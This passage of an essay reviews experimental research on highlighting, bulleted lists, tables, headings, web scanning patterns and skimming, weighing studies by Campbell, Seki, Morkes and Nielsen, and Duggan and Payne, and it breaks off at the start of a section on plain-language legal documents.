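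A limit on marking could help by making the marks stand out more and by making readers decide what to mark. Marzouk's thesis on text marking argues that the benefit comes from the decision. Learners who had specific criteria for what to look for could take that content in without marking it. If so, a writer who supplies the bold type spares readers a decision that would have helped them. But readers are often bad at deciding what to mark. *A closer look at students’ knowledge of effective learning strategies* concludes that highlighting is generally no better than plain reading unless students have some training or awareness of how a text is organised.

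In Mason and colleagues' experiment, students marked on average 62 per cent of the information that the expert had chosen. They marked 59 per cent of the fundamental ideas and 62 per cent of the least important category, so they were no better at spotting the main points than the minor ones. Students who marked more of the expert's choices also scored higher on facts and application. This may not mean that good highlighting helps, because the measure had no penalty for marking too much, and a student who highlighted the whole page would have got a perfect marking score. Students who understood the text better also probably found it easier to see what was important.

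This may explain why highlighting has a poor reputation among psychologists who study learning, despite the positive averages. Miyatsu, Nguyen and McDaniel (2018), in *Five Popular Study Strategies*, note that an influential 2013 review rated students' own highlighting as low in usefulness, partly because the reviewers were comparing it with more effective techniques. Highlighting supplied with the text can do better if whoever marks it knows the subject and roughly what readers need, and marks very little.

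### Marking the wrong passages

Used textbooks often contain a previous owner's highlighting. In experiments published in 1997, Silvers and Kreiner gave students passages with appropriate highlighting, inappropriate highlighting or none. Students with the inappropriate highlighting understood the passage less well, even when they had been warned about it beforehand.

In later experiments, the harm from bad highlighting disappeared when readers chose for themselves what to highlight. Thirty college students did this by using a finger as if it were a highlighter, and another 30 used a real blue highlighter. The students were still poor judges of how well they had understood a badly highlighted passage, so readers may not realise when they have understood one poorly.

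Irrelevant highlights may harm some readers more than others. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak (2017) compared readers who rely on external cues to organise information with readers who organise it themselves. They expected irrelevant highlights to harm comprehension in the first group, but found that it suffered only in the second. They suggest that highlighting points to information without organising it. A surprising difference between subgroups in one study could easily be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that irrelevant highlights can also harm readers who organise information themselves.

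Marks can also make false statements more persuasive. In one experiment, people read stories that contained some factual errors, and the experimenters put certain phrases in red to prompt readers to check them. Readers were instead more likely to repeat an error in a later test if it had appeared in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact. A chatbot that puts a wrong figure in bold may also make the mistake easier to remember, even if the reader questions it.

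## Lists against paragraphs: medicine labels, leaflets and briefing sheets

Unlike bold type, a vertical list breaks up sentences, often removing the words that connected them. US health agencies still recommend lists. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) advises writers of health information to "turn sentences into lists when possible", partly because readers have limited working memory. CDC gives similar advice in *Does the material use bulleted or numbered lists?*, on the grounds that lists are easier to scan and read.

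The experiments support a narrower version of this advice. People usually find or remember separate, similar items more easily in a list than in a paragraph. But they may remember less of the text around the list, and in one experiment people read more slowly when every sentence had its own bullet.

### Medicine instructions

Instructions for taking a medicine suit a list because they consist of separate facts that a patient may need at different times, such as what the drug is for, how much to take and what side effects to expect. In *Medication instruction design*, Morrow, Leirer and colleagues (1996) studied whether older and younger adults share a *schema* for taking medicine, meaning a mental outline of the kinds of information involved. If patients have such an outline, a list can follow it line by line.

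Morrow, Leirer and Altieri had compared lists with paragraphs a year earlier. Older adults preferred the lists, answered questions about the instructions faster when using them, and remembered more of the information.

In 1998 Morrow and a larger team also tested category headers, short labels such as "Dose" that name the kind of information that follows. People with lower working memory capacity understood paragraphs with headers less well than paragraphs without them.

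An invented label suggests why. Suppose it reads, "Purpose: to lower blood pressure. Dose: one tablet. Times: 8 am and 8 pm. Caution: may cause dizziness." In a list, each header starts a line, so a reader who wants the dose can scan down the left edge. In a paragraph, "Dose" appears mid-line, where it is hardly easier to find than "one tablet", and it interrupts a reader who is trying to keep the tablet and the times in mind together. The interruption would presumably be harder on readers with less mental capacity to spare.

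How much a header helps depends on the layout around it. The bold labels in the chatbot's version of the radiator advice serve the same purpose as Morrow's headers, and they may help only because each one starts a new line.

### Rules with several conditions

Official rules often contain conditions that affect one another. Here is an invented example:

> Passengers receive a full refund if the company cancels their train or it arrives more than an hour late, except that passengers with advance tickets receive only half unless the company cancelled the train.

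Someone with an advance ticket whose train was 70 minutes late has to work through an "if", an "or", an "except" and an "unless" to find out what they will get. A table gives the answer in one cell:

| | Standard ticket | Advance ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Company cancelled the train | Full refund | Full refund |
| More than an hour late | Full refund | Half refund |

In 1973, Wright and Reid gave people problems to solve using rules of this kind, presented as prose, a list of short sentences, a table or a flow chart. People were slower and made more mistakes with the prose. The table worked best for easier problems, but the flow chart led to fewer mistakes on harder ones. When people had to work from memory, the table and the flow chart lost much of their advantage.

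Tables and flow charts probably help because they save the reader from combining the conditions. The writer of the refund table has already worked out all four cases, so the passenger only needs to know which one applies. In a flow chart, the reader answers one question at a time and can forget each answer after following the right branch. Neither format helps much once it is out of sight, because a grid of outcomes is hard to memorise and contains no explanation of why they differ.

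Wright and Reid's results are therefore good evidence for using a table in a document that people will consult when making a decision, but weaker evidence for using one to teach people a rule. The results don't favour bullets in particular. Four bullets could state the four refund cases, but a passenger would have to read them one by one to find the right case, and the pattern would be harder to see.

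### What people remember from a list

A medicine label may be just a list, but in most documents a list is part of a longer text, so its effect on the rest of the text matters too. In five studies published in 2014, Jansen examined the effect of lists on both the listed items and the surrounding text, using health flyers, direct mail letters and recipes. Some people read a version with a bulleted list, and others read the same items in a paragraph.

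In three of the studies, people remembered the items better when the items were bulleted. The benefit was smaller when the items were of different kinds, as they would be in a list that mixed a clinic's opening hours with a warning and a reason for getting vaccinated.

In two of the studies, people who saw the bulleted list remembered less of the surrounding text. Readers may take bullets as a sign that the rest of the text matters less, as the Lorches' students did when only some topics had headings. This could be dangerous in a health leaflet that lists symptoms and then explains in an ordinary paragraph when to call a doctor.

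Seki's *Using Lists to Improve Text Access* describes a more detailed test of memory. He wrote four versions of a Japanese passage that gave six reasons for learning or teaching a foreign language. Two versions put the reasons in a vertical list with bullets or numbers. The other two put them in a paragraph and introduced each reason with either a word such as "first" or "second" or a phrase such as "to begin with" or "in addition".

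The 78 college students had one minute to read the passage. They then did sums for two minutes, so that they could not simply repeat what they had just read. After that, they wrote down as many of the reasons as they could. Each reason was worth up to two points, for a maximum of 12. The table shows the average scores.

| Layout | Average score (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Numbered list | 7.1 |
| Bulleted list | 6.6 |
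| Paragraph with "first", "second" | 5.8 |
| Paragraph with phrases such as "in addition" | 5.4 |

The students with lists, whether numbered or bulleted, averaged 6.8, and those with paragraphs averaged 5.6. The effect size is about 0.57, with a margin of error of about 0.45, so the true benefit could be anything from small to very large. The difference between numbered and bulleted lists could easily be due to chance.

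*The Role of Structural Signals in Environmental Advertisements*, a student thesis from Radboud University, reports a similar experiment in which 123 people read an advertisement with four arguments for deleting unwanted emails. Those who saw the arguments in a bulleted or numbered list remembered them better than those who saw them in a paragraph, and again there was no reliable difference between bullets and numbers. The lists did not make the arguments more persuasive.

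Some of the benefit may come from the markers themselves, since numbers can help even when readers can't see a list. Seki describes a 1986 experiment by Lorch and Chen, who displayed a text on a computer one sentence at a time and let people read it only once. Numbering the items still made them easier to recall. People may use the numbers to work out how many things they have to remember, or to place each item in a sequence. Seki argues that these results don't apply to normal reading, in which people can see the whole page and go back to earlier parts.

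### How people reread lists

Seki suspected that lists help because people reread them differently. After the memory test, he asked the students how they had used their minute with the text. Of the 39 who had a list, 22 said they had read it once and then gone back to the main points. Of the 39 who had a paragraph, 13 said they had done the same, and 20 said they had read it only once.

To watch this happen, Seki wrote a computer program that divided the text into 55 short segments. The whole page was visible, but in grey too dim to read properly. When readers held down the mouse button on a segment, it became legible and the program recorded the time. Twenty students used it to read either the bulleted version or the one with phrases such as "in addition". They had up to five minutes and knew that a test would follow.

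| | Bulleted list | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| First reading (seconds) | 87 | 100 |
| Total time, including rereading (seconds) | 181 | 262 |
| Average score (out of 12) | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The two groups' times for a first reading differed by 13 seconds, which was not statistically significant. Students with the list saved time afterwards, when they jumped from one item to another while those with the paragraph mostly reread it in order. Many students with the list told Seki that the bullets and spaces had served as landmarks.

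This fits well with the earlier experiment. Students who had only a minute remembered more from a list, presumably because they spent the last few seconds on the main points. Students who had as long as they needed remembered about as much from either version but finished the list sooner.

Seki concludes that the students understood the list faster, but his results don't support a claim that strong. He tested whether they could recall six reasons, which a reader can do without drawing any inferences from them. He measured an average saving of 81 seconds, but with ten students in each group, the true average could be anywhere from a few seconds to about two and a half minutes. The nearly identical scores don't prove that the two layouts were equally memorable either. Using a mouse to look at the text may also have exaggerated the saving, because each look took more effort than moving one's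 eyes.

### A bullet on every sentence

The least favourable results for bullets come from research for the BBC Audience Lines, a call centre in Glasgow. Its staff answered questions from viewers and listeners about subjects raised in programmes, such as state benefits or cancer. They looked up the answers in briefing sheets while the caller waited, and aimed to finish each call in about two and a half minutes. Each sheet's writer used bullets according to personal taste.

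Campbell (1999), in *An investigation into the effect of formatting manipulations on reading*, first analysed the calls. Long calls took longer mainly because staff could work out what the caller wanted but had trouble finding the information. Campbell then tested in a series of laboratory experiments whether the layout of a sheet could make answers easier to find.

The first used a 1,285-word document about skin disorders. One version had ordinary paragraphs. Another kept the paragraphs but started every sentence on a new line with a bullet, which Campbell calls "blanket" bulleting. A third dropped the paragraphs and put a blank line between sentences. All three had the same wording, so the comparison avoids the problem that lists are often shorter than the prose they replace.

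Twenty-four students each read one version on paper, carefully and only once. Campbell then read out 24 questions and timed how long the students took to find each answer in the document. They searched the version they had read for some questions and a different version for others.

Students who had read the ordinary paragraphs found answers faster, whichever version they were searching. Students were also faster when they searched the version they had read, so they must have remembered something about how it looked or where things were. No version was reliably easier to search than the others. If bullets helped readers locate information, the bulleted version should have been quicker for everyone to search.

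The second experiment used a computer screen and an eye tracker. Twelve students read the skin document, six with ordinary paragraphs and six with a bullet on every sentence. Campbell divided both versions into the same seven pages. After each question, one page appeared, and the student had to decide whether it contained the answer.

| | Read ordinary paragraphs | Read bulleted sentences |
|---|---|---|
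| Reading speed (words per minute) | 273 | 188 |
| Times the eyes stopped on each page | 138 | 189 |
| Average length of each stop (milliseconds) | 217 | 236 |
| Search time when the answer was on the page (seconds) | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Search time when it was not (seconds) | 3.1 | 5.7 |

At these speeds, a student would need about 4.7 minutes to read the whole document in paragraphs and 6.8 minutes with bullets, or 45 per cent longer. (Campbell also writes that a bulleted page took twice as long to read, but neither the reading speeds nor the eye movements fit that claim.) The extra time did not improve later searches. Students given bullets were about as quick as the others when the answer was on the page, but took nearly twice as long to decide that it was missing.

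Campbell suggests that people may treat each bulleted sentence as a separate paragraph. They would then have less reason to connect it with the sentence before and would be less able to predict what it was about. This would leave them with a weaker grasp of what each page covered, making it harder to reject a page without checking every line.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each group had only six people, so one or two unusual readers could have changed the averages considerably. Campbell also analysed the search times by comparing questions, not people, which doesn't account for chance differences between the two groups of students. The students who got the bullets may, by chance, have been more careful than the others. Careful people read slowly and check a page thoroughly before saying that something isn't there, which could explain both results even if the bullets had no effect.

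In a later experiment in the thesis, eighteen people read documents in several layouts, including paragraphs and blanket bullets. They then had to point, on a blurred image of the page, to where a piece of information had been. This time reading speed did not differ between the layouts. Campbell points out that people read unusually slowly because they knew they would have to remember locations. Even so, blanket bullets evidently don't always slow reading.

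### Bullets under an opening sentence

Campbell recognised that bulleting every sentence is rather unnatural and tried a small change. The first sentence of each paragraph, which Campbell calls a *stem*, stood on its own without a bullet, and the remaining sentences appeared below it as an indented list. The stem usually introduced or explained the rest of the paragraph.

This removed the disadvantage. Students read the documents with stems as fluently as ordinary paragraphs, as measured by reading time and eye movements. When they later searched for answers, they were faster with the stems and bullets than with the paragraphs. Campbell found this both on paper and on screen.

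Readers' eyes landed on the stems no more often than on the same sentences in ordinary paragraphs, so the benefit does not seem to come from skipping from stem to stem to find the right part of the page. The stems and bullets also gave students no overall advantage when they searched documents they had not read. The benefit therefore seems to arise during the first reading, perhaps because the stem gives people a topic to which they can attach the items below. This would fit the Lorches' finding that readers connect new details to a paragraph's topic sentence.

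Campbell designed the test with blurred pages to see whether stems also give a page a more memorable shape. People were only slightly better at locating information in the documents with stems, and the difference could have been due to chance, so the reason for the benefit remains unclear. Its size relative to blanket bullets is also uncertain, because Campbell timed searches with each kind of bullet in separate experiments, using different documents. A better test would time the same people using the same documents in all three layouts.

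The lack of any benefit in unread documents matters because call centre staff, though encouraged to read the briefing sheets before their shifts, did not always have time. Headings seem much more useful than bullets to someone seeing a sheet for the first time, judging by the search times in Cauchard and colleagues' experiment. A searcher can use a heading to skip a whole section, whereas a bullet shows only where an item begins. Campbell deliberately left headings out of the documents, and adding them might have made more difference than any arrangement of bullets.

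### Websites and handouts

Other studies of lists have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Karreman and Loorbach (2007), in *Paragraphs or Lists?*, had more than 300 people browse one of two versions of a website, one written in paragraphs and the other mainly in numbered lists. People with the lists visited more pages and liked the site better, which Karreman and Loorbach describe as better performance.

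With so many people, chance is less of a worry here than in Campbell's experiments. But neither result shows that people with the lists understood the site better. They may have opened more pages because the earlier ones were quick and pleasant to read, or because they hadn't found what they wanted, and people can like a site without understanding it better. Jansen also found that people rated the bulleted version more highly in two of his five studies, so lists seem to have some appeal apart from their effect on memory.

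*Plain text works best*, an article in the British teachers' magazine Tes, describes research with the opposite result. Emma Clayes and Kyle Smith, of Perth College in Scotland, gave students information about *Macbeth* as a plain transcript, a podcast or a handout with bullet points and underlining. The students were taking Higher English, a course for older school pupils and college students. On a test of content and analysis, students averaged 19 out of 30 with the transcript, 15 with the podcast and 12 with the formatted handout.

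Only 13 students took part, about four for each format, so one strong student could have raised a group's average by several points. Clayes and Smith were therefore cautious about the results. They repeated the study the following year and got similar results. In another study, psychology students averaged 8 out of 10 with plain text and 6 with formatted text.

The students' writing may help explain the scores. Those who had read plain text wrote longer answers in full sentences and paragraphs. The psychology students with the formatted handout wrote much like the handout, in bullet points with underlined headings above short sections. A marker looking for analysis would probably give such an answer a lower mark, even if the student had understood the subject just as well. The lower scores could reflect how students expressed themselves as well as what they had learned. To separate the two,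 Clayes and Smith could have added multiple-choice questions, which require no writing.

The bullets also came with underlining, so these studies can't show which of the two caused the poorer results. "The same information" also doesn't necessarily mean the same sentences. A handout in note form could easily leave out the explanations that connect one point to the next, which readers would need for a test of analysis.

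### What to put in a list

Jansen's finding about mixed items is the most direct evidence that the value of a list depends on its contents. The other experiments suggest the same only indirectly, because they differ in many other ways. Seki's reasons, Morrow's medicine instructions and the arguments about email are all items that make sense on their own. Campbell's document was a continuous explanation of the skin and its disorders, split into bullets at every full stop, whether or not a new point began there.

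Seki's bullets were also much longer, and most contained two or more sentences. In the last one, for example, he wrote that language teaching helps to maintain the school system, then explained that students need the courses to graduate and that teachers would lose their jobs without them. The reason and the argument for it stayed together in one bullet.

Splitting a sentence into bullets can hide how its ideas are connected. In prose, the radiator advice includes the sentence "Losing the air lowers the pressure in the system, so check the gauge on the boiler and add water if it reads below 1 bar." A writer might turn this into two bullets, "Pressure in the system falls" and "Check the boiler gauge". A reader who already understands heating systems will see the connection, but a beginner may not realise that letting out the air caused the pressure to fall, or that the fall in pressure is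 the reason to check the gauge. Keeping the whole sentence in a single bullet would avoid the problem.

Converting a paragraph into a list can lose information, even when a list suits the content. The CDC illustrates its advice with a paragraph about the risk factors for type 2 diabetes and a list to replace it. The list begins "You may be at risk for type 2 diabetes if you", and each bullet completes the sentence. A list works well here because the risk factors are parallel and readers only need to check whether any of them applies. But the paragraph described being overweight or obese as one of the major risk factors, while the bullet reads only "Are overweight or obese", so readers can no longer tell that this factor matters more than most. Adding two or three words to the bullet would restore the point.

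Lists also suit steps, since people often follow them one at a time and need to find their place again after each one. A list of steps also gives the writer an obvious place to put a warning. *Product warning labels*, an article in the University of Michigan's newspaper, the University Record, describes experiments in which a researcher named Frantz secretly filmed people using a drain cleaner and a wood sealant. When he moved information from the safety warnings into the directions for use, the share of people who read it rose from 48 to 82 per cent. When the directions included explicit precautions, such as "open a window", people were six times as likely to comply as with the original label. On this evidence, a warning to let the radiator cool belongs just before the step of opening the valve, because fewer people would read it in a separate list of precautions.

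One rough way to decide whether a passage suits a list is to shuffle its sentences. Risk factors for diabetes lose almost nothing when shuffled, so they can go in bullets. If the sentences make sense separately but their order matters, they are probably steps and would suit a numbered list. If shuffling leaves a "this" or a "therefore" with nothing to refer to, the sentences depend on each other, and the writer has to keep the linked ones together in one bullet or leave the passage as a paragraph.

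## Web pages written for scanning: the 1997 Nebraska study and after

Much of the advice to use bullets, subheadings and bold keywords on the web goes back to an experiment in the summer of 1997. The usability researchers John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen built five versions of a website about Nebraska and had people carry out the same tasks with each. In *How Users Read on the Web*, Nielsen (1997) reported that a version that was concise, easy to scan and free of promotional language scored 124 per cent higher for usability than the version they started from.

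### Five ways to describe Nebraska

That starting version, the control, used the promotional style of many commercial sites. One paragraph described Nebraska as full of internationally recognised attractions. It then named the six most popular, including Carhenge (a copy of Stonehenge made of old cars), and gave each one's 1996 visitor numbers. The table shows how the other versions changed this paragraph and how much higher each scored than the control.

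| Version | Change to the paragraph | Gain in usability |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Cuts the boast and the visitor figures | 58% |
| Scannable | Keeps every word but puts the six places in a bulleted list | 47% |
| Objective | Replaces the boast with "Nebraska has several attractions" | 27% |
| Combined | Cuts the boast and the figures and uses a bulleted list | 124% |

On average, fewer than 14 people used each version in the Nebraska test. *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* (Morkes and Nielsen, 1997) reports 81 participants across three studies. The first study had 11, which leaves 70 for the second study and the Nebraska test, which was the third.

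The usability score combined four measures of performance and one of self-reported satisfaction. The performance measures were how long the tasks took, how many errors people made, what they remembered, and how well they knew the site's structure.

The three separate gains add up to 132 per cent, slightly more than the combined version's 124 per cent. If the three changes had worked independently, their effects would have multiplied, and the combined version would have scored 1.58 × 1.47 × 1.27 = 2.95 times as high as the control, a gain of 195 per cent. The changes evidently overlap. For example, cutting the boast makes the paragraph shorter and more objective, and removing the visitor figures leaves less to organise in a list. With so few people, chance may also have shifted any of these percentages a good deal.

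None of the five measures tests comprehension. Time and errors mostly measure how well people find facts, the memory measure tests recall, and satisfaction is a form of preference.

The 124 per cent gain can't be credited to bullets either, because the combined version also had far fewer words and a different tone. The scannable version is the fairest test of layout because it kept the control's text, and it gained 47 per cent. Even that gain may not be due to bullets alone, as Nielsen's advice for scannable text also includes meaningful subheadings and highlighted keywords. He also advises using half the usual number of words or fewer, and the concise version gained the most of the three versions that made a single change. A chatbot that adds bullets and bold to a long answer follows only part of this advice.

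Nielsen had expected people to like the objective version better, but was surprised that they also performed better with it. He guessed that readers of the promotional text spent effort doubting it. When they read that Nebraska is full of internationally recognised attractions, for example, they might think "no, it's not", which would slow them down.

### The white papers from Sun

Morkes and Nielsen then applied the same guidelines to pages from the website of Sun, a computer company. Nielsen Norman Group's *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages* describes this follow-up and gives the figures behind the final score.

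Morkes and Nielsen rewrote two Sun Microsystems white papers, one about the market for the Java programming language and one about new media. They cut the text to 54 per cent of its length and divided it into seven pages averaging 346 words, where the originals had been two pages averaging 2,232. They added tables of contents, section summaries, headings, lists, and bold and coloured keywords, and removed buzzwords such as "paradigm".

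Twenty-one people with technical jobs, such as system administrators and software developers, each used either the original or the rewritten site. They searched for two facts, then decided which characteristic of Java was the most important and why. After a questionnaire, they had eight minutes to study the site before a short exam. The exam included multiple-choice questions and a task to recall the characteristics of Java.

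| | Original | Rewritten | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the three tasks (seconds) | 637 | 315 | 80% |
| Errors in the two searches | 0.91 | 0.10 | 809% |
| Memory (out of 1) | 0.33 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.7 | 37% |

To get a single score, Morkes and Nielsen turned each gain into a ratio and took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the four ratios and taking the fourth root:

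(1.80 × 9.09 × 2.00 × 1.37)^(1/4) = 2.59

The rewritten site was therefore 159 per cent better overall. One of the ratios behind this figure looks wrong, since 637 seconds is 2.02 times 315 seconds, not 1.80 times. Correcting it would raise the overall gain to about 166 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the score depends heavily on a handful of wrong answers. The error figures match ten mistakes among 11 people with the original site and one mistake among ten people with the rewritten one. If the second group had made two mistakes, the overall gain would have fallen from 159 to 118 per cent. If they had made none, the gain would have been infinite. Without the error measure, it would be about 70 per cent.

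The rewritten site still did better on every measure, and the gain in memory had an effect size of about 1.1, plus or minus about 0.9. But the rewritten site was also shorter, which may explain much of that gain. In eight minutes, someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about four-fifths of the rewritten site and less than half of the original. Readers of the shorter site would therefore have seen more of what the exam covered, regardless of layout.

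The question about Java was the only task that required judgement, and the time people spent on it counted towards the score, but the quality of their answers did not. Morkes and Nielsen thought people using the original site made more errors because they lost patience with long blocks of text and guessed. If so, the rewritten site made searching easier, but this doesn't show that it improved understanding.

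People also rated the rewritten site as covering its subject more completely (7 out of 10, against 6), although it had about half as much text. Nielsen Norman Group also reports a story from a Boeing manager who changed only the layout of a home page to make it easier to scan. Several users complimented him on including more information. The cleaner layout may have helped them notice information that was already there, but it may also have made the page seem to contain more than it did.

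### The F-shaped pattern

Nielsen based his case for scannable text partly on reading behaviour, reporting that 79 per cent of the people he and Morkes tested always scanned a new page, while only 16 per cent read it word by word. *Usefulness in Web-Writing*, a page of US government guidance, repeats the 79 per cent figure as a reason to use headings and short paragraphs. But how people read depends on what they want. One task in the first of the 1997 studies was to use a magazine's website to find out about a chef's restaurant in a Las Vegas casino, which gave people little reason to read every word.

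In 2006 Nielsen's consultancy described an F-shaped pattern in how people look at web pages, based on eye-tracking research with 232 people. According to The Next Web (2015), people scan a line across the top of the text, then run down the left side looking for keywords in headings or in the first sentences of paragraphs. When something catches their attention, they read across again, which adds another bar to the F.

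The best-known evidence is a set of heatmaps, images that colour a page according to where people looked. Nielsen Norman Group's *F-Shaped Pattern of Reading on Web* (2020) includes one that combines the gazes of more than 45 people. A combined image can show an F even if no one person's eyes traced one. This would happen if everyone read the opening lines, some stopped after one paragraph and others after three, and many glanced at the start of a line before abandoning it.

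Morrison (2017), in *Does the famous F-shape pattern in eye tracking really exist?*, reported no evidence of the pattern in the extensive eye-tracking data held by his company, EyeQuant. This claim comes from a company blog and deserves some caution, but Nielsen Norman Group has itself qualified the original finding. It wrote in a later article that many people had misinterpreted the F pattern, which is only one of several common patterns, and that the pattern is bad for readers and good design can prevent it.

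Headings change where people look. In *Text scanning patterns*, Chapman (2020) refers to four patterns that Nielsen Norman Group has identified. In one, the "layer cake", people look from heading to heading and skip the text in between until a heading seems relevant, much as Cauchard and colleagues' students seem to have done.

Scanning a page in an F-shaped pattern, mostly along the top and left edge, is sensible when the page has no headings, because writers often put important things first and every line begins on the left. But readers who scan this way skip words because of their position, so they can easily miss a crucial condition at the end of a line. Good headings let readers decide what to skip based on the subject.

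Links can also guide attention. *The Impact of Skim Reading and Navigation When Reading Hyperlinks* (2020) describes two eye-tracking experiments on web text. In the first, people reading for comprehension fully processed both linked and unlinked words. In the second, people could click the links to move between pages, and they fully processed only the linked words, even when they were supposed to be reading for comprehension. Readers seem to take links as signs of importance, as they may with bold type, though links also let them move to other pages.

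### How many headings a searcher needs

If headings help people scan, more headings might help further. Kools, Ruiter and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The effects of headings in information mapping on search speed* by varying a printed health education text according to Information Mapping, a writing method that splits a text into small chunks and gives each one a heading.

People found information faster when the text had headings, but additional headings made no difference to their speed. Changing the order of the information to suit the method had no effect either. Yet people rated the version with the most headings higher on some questions about the layout. Under a score that averages satisfaction with performance, like the Nebraska study's, the extra headings would count as an improvement in usability even though they didn't make people faster.

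### Skimming against the clock

Scanning is worthwhile only if readers learn something useful from it. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) asked whether someone without enough time to read a whole text should skim all of it or read half of it properly. Earlier experiments had found little evidence that skimming works. In Masson's 1982 experiments, people who read faster lost about as much of the important information as of the unimportant.

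For their first experiment, Duggan and Payne adapted two articles from *Scientific American*, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each article had a little over 3,000 words on 11 pages, and each page had its own heading. Thirty-two students at the University of Manchester skimmed one article and read the first or second half of the other at their normal speed. They had just over five minutes for each task. To finish a whole article in that time, they would have had to read 600 words a minute, and a normal speed is about 225.

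The students then judged whether 54 statements were true or false. A third dealt with important ideas in the text, a third dealt with minor details, and a third required an inference. For example, the text said that identical twins were more likely than other siblings to both have ADHD, and the students had to judge whether the similarity between twins was purely due to their environment. The table shows the percentage of statements they judged correctly, calculated from Duggan and Payne's figures. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

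| | Skimmed the whole text | Read half the text |
|---|---|---|
| Important ideas | 78% | 69% |
| Minor details | 65% | 65% |
| Inferences | 73% | 71% |

Skimming reliably improved memory for the important ideas but made no reliable difference to memory for details or to inferences. Skimmers were also more likely to answer "true", whether or not the statement was true. They accepted 40 per cent of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32 per cent for students who had read half the text. Duggan and Payne suggest skimmers may have felt they knew more of the text than they did.

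Duggan and Payne compared skimming with reading half a text, so their result gives little evidence of what people lose by skimming something they have time to read. They point out that slower readers pick up the minor ideas that supply context and connect the parts of a text, and they recommend reading the whole text when a deeper understanding matters.

Skimmers could do well by finding the important sentences or simply by seeing a little of everything. The second experiment helps to separate these explanations because the comparison students saw half of every paragraph, instead of half the article, with rows of X's covering the rest. Skimming now had no reliable advantage, even for the important ideas. Skimmers judged 74 per cent of statements about these ideas correctly, compared with 72 per cent for students who saw the first halves of the paragraphs and 71 per cent for those who saw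 the second halves. Most of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from seeing a little of everything.

In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements from their earlier work and took a more favourable view of skimmers. They concluded that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory for the text's meaning. A reanalysis of the same recordings is weaker support than a new experiment would be, and the comparison with half-paragraphs still suggests that any gain from choosing well was small.

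### When skimmers leave a passage

Skimmers have to decide whether to skip a passage before they have read it. Duggan and Payne think they do this by *satisficing*, which means settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A skimmer starts a paragraph and tracks how quickly it provides useful information. When the rate falls below an acceptable level, the skimmer jumps to the start of the next paragraph. When there is little time and a lot of text, the acceptable level is high, and most paragraphs soon fall below it.

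The eye-tracking data from the second experiment, usable for 28 of the 32 students, fit this account. Skimmers tended to glance over a whole page before reading. They then spent longer on each word in the first half of a paragraph than in the second, and longer on paragraphs near the top of the page. They also spent more time on the article's early pages than on its late ones, but did not show the F-shaped pattern.

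The extra time on early pages could mean that people started too slowly and had to hurry later. Students who read only half the text in the first experiment did the same. That explains less well the extra time on the first halves of paragraphs, because a reader running out of time would have no reason to leave each paragraph in the middle. But Duggan and Payne do not know how readers measure the rate at which they gain information, so the details of their account are still guesswork.

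An earlier experiment by Reader and Payne suggests that readers can judge a text from its content alone. They gave people 15 minutes to study four texts about the heart that differed in difficulty. Readers who knew more about the subject spent more of their time on the harder texts, which they could identify only from the content. *Adaptive browsing* (2012) reports further evidence that people divide their time by monitoring texts as they read, and that they adjust to their goals, the time available and the text's difficulty.

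The clearest lesson for writers is to put a paragraph's main point first, because a skimmer is likely to see the first sentence and may never reach the last. This helps even without bullets or bold. Every version of Duggan and Payne's articles had headings, so their experiments did not measure how much the headings contributed.

Navigation also made a difference when Duggan and Payne turned the articles into small websites for their last two experiments. On one site, students could move only up and down a hierarchy of pages, and skimming gave them no advantage over reading half the site. On the other, pages also had links to their neighbours, and the advantage for important ideas returned (75 per cent correct against 67). The two sites had different groups of students, so this is not a direct comparison. But the result fits how often students went back to a page, about seven times on the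 first site and about five on the second, since going back uses up time they could spend reading.

### A news story told without a story

News organisations have also tried replacing paragraphs with formats that are easier to scan. The Poynter Institute, an American school for journalists, tested this in 2007 as part of a larger eye-tracking project. Stark Adam, Quinn and Edmonds (2007) describe three versions of a report on bird flu, each made for both print and the web. The first was a conventional article with a headline and a photograph. The second moved some of the information into a map and a fact box. The third replaced the whole narrative with a map, questions and answers, a chart of numbers and other graphics.

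Each person read one version for up to five minutes, without knowing that a test would follow, and then answered nine factual questions. Of the 156 people who got at least seven right, 46 per cent had read the version without a narrative, 28 per cent the mixed version and 26 per cent the conventional article. The researchers handed out the versions in rotation, so the three groups were probably about the same size. If so, readers of the version without a narrative were about 1.7 times as likely as the others to get at least seven right, a difference too large to put down to chance. Nine of the ten people with perfect scores had also read that version.

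This is good evidence that people can pick up facts more easily from maps, charts and questions and answers than from an article. It is weaker evidence about headings and bullets, because the third version changed almost everything about the presentation at once. The test also suited that version, because people answered questions about separate facts and didn't have to explain how one event led to another, which is what a narrative is for.

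The medium also mattered. Of those who read the third version in print, 43 per cent got at least seven answers right, compared with 25 per cent of those who read it online. Stark Adam and colleagues point out that the printed version fitted on a single page, while the online one spread over as many as six screens. The web pages also looked unlike the news sites people were used to. Keeping everything in view may therefore have helped the format work, as it did for the tables and flow charts in Wright and Reid's experiment.

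Readers of the version without a narrative were also more inclined to agree that it covered bird flu thoroughly, although all three versions contained the same information. Stark Adam had found a similar advantage for graphics in 1991, when about 400 students each read one of four versions of a story about a plane crash. Those who read the text with both a photograph and a graphic answered more questions correctly than the others. She noted that both stories were full of numbers and other facts, and warned journalists against using alternative formats for every story.

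## Contracts, jury instructions and privacy notices rewritten in plain language

People who rewrite a document in plain language usually shorten its sentences, replace its technical words and add headings and lists. The result, like the combined version of Morkes and Nielsen's Nebraska site, differs from the original in both wording and layout. The most useful experiments on legal writing changed only the wording. Readers generally understood or remembered more, so a good part of the benefit doesn't depend on layout. We can't tell from these experiments how much layout would add, because they didn't compare the new wording in paragraphs with the same wording in lists.

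Michigan Bar Journal (2021) reports scores out of 100 for two leases, one in traditional legal language and one in plain language. The plain lease scored higher for expression (60 against 44), and its lead was larger for structure and design (66 against 43). Small-business users gave the traditional lease 42 for effectiveness, but they may have disliked its sentences, its appearance or both.

### One clause, three kinds of change

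An invented clause from a lease makes it easier to separate the changes:

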